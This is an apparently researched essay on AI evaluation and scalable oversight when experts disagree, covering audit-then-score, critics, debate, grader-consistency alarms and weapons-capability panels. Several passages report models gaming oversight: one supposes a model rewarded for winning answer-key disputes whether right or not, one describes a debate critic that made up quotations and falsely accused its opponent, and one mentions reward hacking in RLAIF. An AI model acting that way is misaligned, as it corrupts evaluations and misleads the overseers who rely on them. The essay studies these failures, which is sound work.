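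The larger limitation is that the questions experts dispute often have no outcome to check. For example, no one will deliberately expose people to a solvent for 20 years to see whether it causes cancer. An evaluator can test a model on questions that do have outcomes, but must then assume that its skill carries over to the disputed ones. Cooke's method relies on the same assumption when it uses seed questions to score experts.

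A correct outcome may also be weak evidence of how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions that get the final answer while bypassing the science that the item was meant to test. For example, a model can find a number by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it, and skip the analysis. Checking each step doesn't catch this, because every step is correct. Three model auditors looked for such shortcuts in the same 300 solutions. Gemini flagged 26.4% of them, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. So deciding whether the model did the science takes judgement, even when the final answer can be checked reliably.

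### Letting models challenge the answer key

If models are sometimes right where the answer key is wrong, they could be allowed to challenge it. Models have already exposed errors in mathematics and physics keys, and *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) made such challenges a regular procedure. The study used "deep research reports", which are long reviews of the scientific literature written by AI agents. Specialists with PhD-level training judged whether claims in reports on their own subject were supported. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly.

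The specialists would be wrong about ordinary claims less often than that figure suggests. Of the 143 hidden tests, 120 contained an error that the researchers had planted, so a specialist who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists would score 60.8% if they accepted 95% of the true claims and caught 54% of the planted errors. At those same rates, on a more natural mix with 27% of claims unsupported, they would be right about 84% of the time but would still miss nearly half of the errors.

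The procedure, called audit-then-score, has four steps.

1. A model judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the key, it submits its evidence.
3. An auditor, here the specialist, compares this evidence with the reasoning already on file and accepts or rejects the change.
4. The researchers update the key and score the model against the new version.

The specialists went through three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger agent. Their accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The table breaks down their decisions, and its totals match the first round.

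| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The specialists were right 61% of the time on their own and 80% after the audit, while the agent was right 73% of the time. They accepted most of the agent's good corrections, but they also gave up the right answer in 17% of the cases where they had been right and the agent wrong (2.8 out of 16.1).

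These agents had no incentive to mislead anyone. Suppose a model disputes 200 correct labels because of its own mistakes, and auditors accept its objections at the same 17% rate. About 35 of its mistakes then enter the answer key, which raises its score and makes other models lose marks for correct answers. Training a model to score well under this procedure would reward it for winning disputes, whether or not it was right.

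I think the mistakes that experts and models share are the bigger problem, because nobody disputes them. The specialist and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden tests, and the specialists corrected none of these errors. If a model has learned to copy the experts, the answers it copied never trigger an audit. Auditors would therefore also have to recheck a random sample of the undisputed labels, as with the physics audits.

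Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can gradually fit the key to the tendencies of the models and auditors involved. They plan to record every version of the key, start an audit only when a new model beats the current key on the hidden tests, and have experts recheck the key when more than 5% of its verdicts have changed. They also tried accepting a change only if an auditing agent agreed with the specialist. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

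The audits took fairly little of the experts' time, since the initial labelling took about two thirds of it. But the hidden tests have clear answers by design, so they can't measure how well auditors handle a claim that experts dispute. The agents also compare claims only with published literature, which doesn't help much when published findings conflict or don't address the claim.

### Do critiques and debates help?

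Some researchers have tried to help a judge, such as an auditor, weigh evidence by providing an AI critic. In a *critique*, a model points out possible flaws in an answer. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them.

Models can already criticise research about as usefully as good human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models.

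| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and made about nine on average. The limit may have helped the models in the last column, since they had to pick their most important points.

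A judge who relies on such a critic also needs to spot the 14% to 18% of its criticisms that are wrong, and the scientists found this difficult. Two scientists independently rated whether 908 of the criticisms were correct. They agreed on 85.8% of them, but kappa was only 0.28. If both rejected criticisms at the same rate, they both rejected only about a fifth of the criticisms that at least one of them rejected. Using several models as critics also adds less than it seems to, because pairs of criticisms from different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different human reviewers.

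Judges who know less than the model tend to defer to it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question an older OpenAI model, and knew that it was usually but not always right. They answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

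Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, participants checked a model's long answers by searching the web and became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones.

Debate has had mixed results too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technical development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

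| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People advised by a single model | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge of a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge of a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The debates corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is too low to rely on when tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time. The statements also had settled answers, so the experiment shows that debate can move lay people towards what experts already know, which is easier than settling a question that divides experts.

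When the judges deliberated in groups of similar members, those in the minority changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups. On COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that model judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the corresponding people. So the finding that debate helps people more than models may not hold for every kind of claim or judge.

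*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mainly by stopping it from approving wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

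Further rounds may matter more when debate is part of a model's training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a deliberately weakened judge benefited more from further rounds. It also describes a critic that routinely made up quotations or falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, and that easily swayed the judge.

If Elasky and colleagues are right, critics will help least with the questions that divide experts. When a critic says that an input will break a program, a judge can run the program on that input. In toxicology, a judge can look up a study that a critic says was misquoted, or redo a calculation. But if a critic objects that mouse tumours are a poor guide to human cancer, the judge has nothing to run or look up and can only decide whom to believe.

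Replacing the human judge with a model doesn't remove the difficulty. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could pick the sound proposal from pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. Leading models often failed, and their choice sometimes depended on which proposal came first. They also favoured detailed, conventional-looking designs even when the detail contained the flaw. Real proposals would be harder to judge, because they may have several weaknesses and come without a sound version for comparison.

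Most of these experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), also by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, argues that this isn't enough. If a judge rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but can name the real flaw in only 50, the other 30 rejections were lucky or rested on something superficial, and may not recur on harder problems. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with experts' notes on whether each solution is sound and where it goes wrong. Researchers can use these notes to check whether a critic found the real flaw or just persuaded the judge, but the check still depends on experts having identified the flaw correctly.

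### What can be checked without an answer key?

Disagreement between experts can be informative even when nobody knows the right answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two experts who give different answers can't both be entirely right, while two who agree on every answer could be entirely right or entirely wrong.

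Suppose two raters agree on 80% of yes/no items. On the other 20%, exactly one of them is right, which adds 10 points to their average accuracy. The items they agree on can add anywhere from 0 points, if both are always wrong, to 80 points, if both are always right. We can therefore conclude only that their average accuracy is between 10% and 90%. With three or more possible answers, the lower limit is zero, because both raters can also be wrong when they disagree.

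Sometimes graders' totals alone show that at least one of them is unreliable. Suppose toxicologist A calls 10 of 100 chemicals hazards and toxicologist B calls 60 hazards. A can have found more than half of the hazards only if there are fewer than 20. B can have cleared more than half of the harmless chemicals only if there are fewer than 80 of those, which means more than 20 hazards. Both can't be true, so at least one toxicologist is wrong about half or more of the hazards or of the harmless chemicals. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this kind of reasoning to build alarms for model graders. The alarm doesn't identify which grader is at fault, and it doesn't go off if both make the same mistakes.

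An evaluator can learn more if experts can rule answers out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that no single specialist can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease. For each question, the evaluator picks one of the answer options at random and asks a specialist in the relevant field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the evaluator records whether the model avoided that option.

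A model that knows the answer always avoids the ruled-out option, while a model that is wrong picks it with a chance of 1/(*K* − 1). If the model avoids the ruled-out options on a share *q* of the questions, its estimated accuracy is

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four options and a model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the correct one, so at this level of accuracy the evaluator needs almost four times as many labels for the same precision.

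The method requires each expert to know less, but it depends on the experts being right when they rule out an answer. Suppose they rule out the true answer in 5% of cases. The model that is really 70% accurate then avoids the ruled-out option only 87% of the time, and its estimated accuracy falls to 61%, because it is penalised for correct answers that the experts wrongly rejected. A model that shared the experts' mistakes would lose less.

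### How sure does an overseer need to be?

An overseer often has to act before the question is settled, and the right action depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose missing a hazardous chemical does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that a chemical is hazardous, the expected harm is 20*p* from ignoring it and 1 − *p* from flagging it. Flagging is better whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%.

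| Decision | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Send a chemical for further tests | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Sort chemicals when both mistakes cost the same | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Withdraw a medicine that helps many patients | 1 to 4 | 80% |

A majority label effectively sets the threshold at half the votes, whatever the label is used for. Suppose each of 1,000 chemicals has a 10% chance of being a hazard, and missing one hazard is as bad as raising 20 false alarms. A model that clears every chemical is right about 90% of the time but misses about 100 hazards, which is as bad as 2,000 false alarms. A model that flags every chemical is right only about 10% of the time, but it misses no hazards and raises about 900 false alarms. Ranking the two models by accuracy therefore puts them in the wrong order for anyone deciding which chemicals to test.

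If the threshold for caution is about a 5% chance of a hazard, one dissenter on a panel of five may be enough to justify it. But a vote share is not a probability. If all five experts put the chance of a hazard at 10%, nobody dissents, even though that chance is above the threshold.

A lone dissent can also reflect either a mistake or knowledge the other experts lack. Suppose 30% of such chemicals are hazards, and each expert is independently right 85% of the time. If four experts say a chemical is not a hazard and one says it is, the probability that it is a hazard is only about 0.2%, because the dissenter has probably made a mistake. But if the dissenter is the only one who has read a new study, or who knows that an old one was flawed, the probability could be far above 5%. The quickest way to tell these cases apart is to ask the dissenter for their reasons. Asking every expert for a calibrated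 probability would also help.

The same four-to-one item may therefore need different labels for different purposes. A regulator might send the chemical for testing, while a developer might leave it out of a training set to avoid rewarding either answer. An evaluator comparing two models might report it separately. All three need each expert's answer and reasons, not just the majority label.

### Expert panels in safety evaluations

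AI developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and publish the results in the reports that accompany new models. Specialists typically write and check the questions, answer them to provide a human baseline, probe the model by hand, and grade its plans or advice with a rubric. The reports usually compare the model's average scores with the experts' scores, but contain much less information about how much the experts disagreed.

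Virologists scored 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own areas. When a developer reports that a model beats that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the experts' low score comes from lack of knowledge and how much from reasonable disagreement with the answer key.

OpenAI's benchmarks outside weapons testing show two ways of handling disagreement. LifeSciBench's 90% rule keeps most disputes out of the test. For HealthBench, OpenAI released the physicians' individual judgements, which let outside researchers measure how often the physicians disagreed. Developers have good reason to keep dangerous questions secret, but they could still publish how the experts' votes split.

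Errors in the answer key are especially risky in these tests because they make a capable model look safer than it is. If a developer plans to add safeguards once a model scores above 90%, and 10% of the key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer will score only 90% and never trigger them.

Majority votes can give false reassurance in the same way. Suppose five biologists grade a model's plan for producing a pathogen, and four think it would fail. The fifth has worked with a similar organism and thinks the plan would succeed. The average grade is low and the majority label is "not dangerous", but wrongly dismissing the plan could do far more than 20 times the harm of a false alarm. The developer should find out what the fifth biologist knows before relying on the average or the label.
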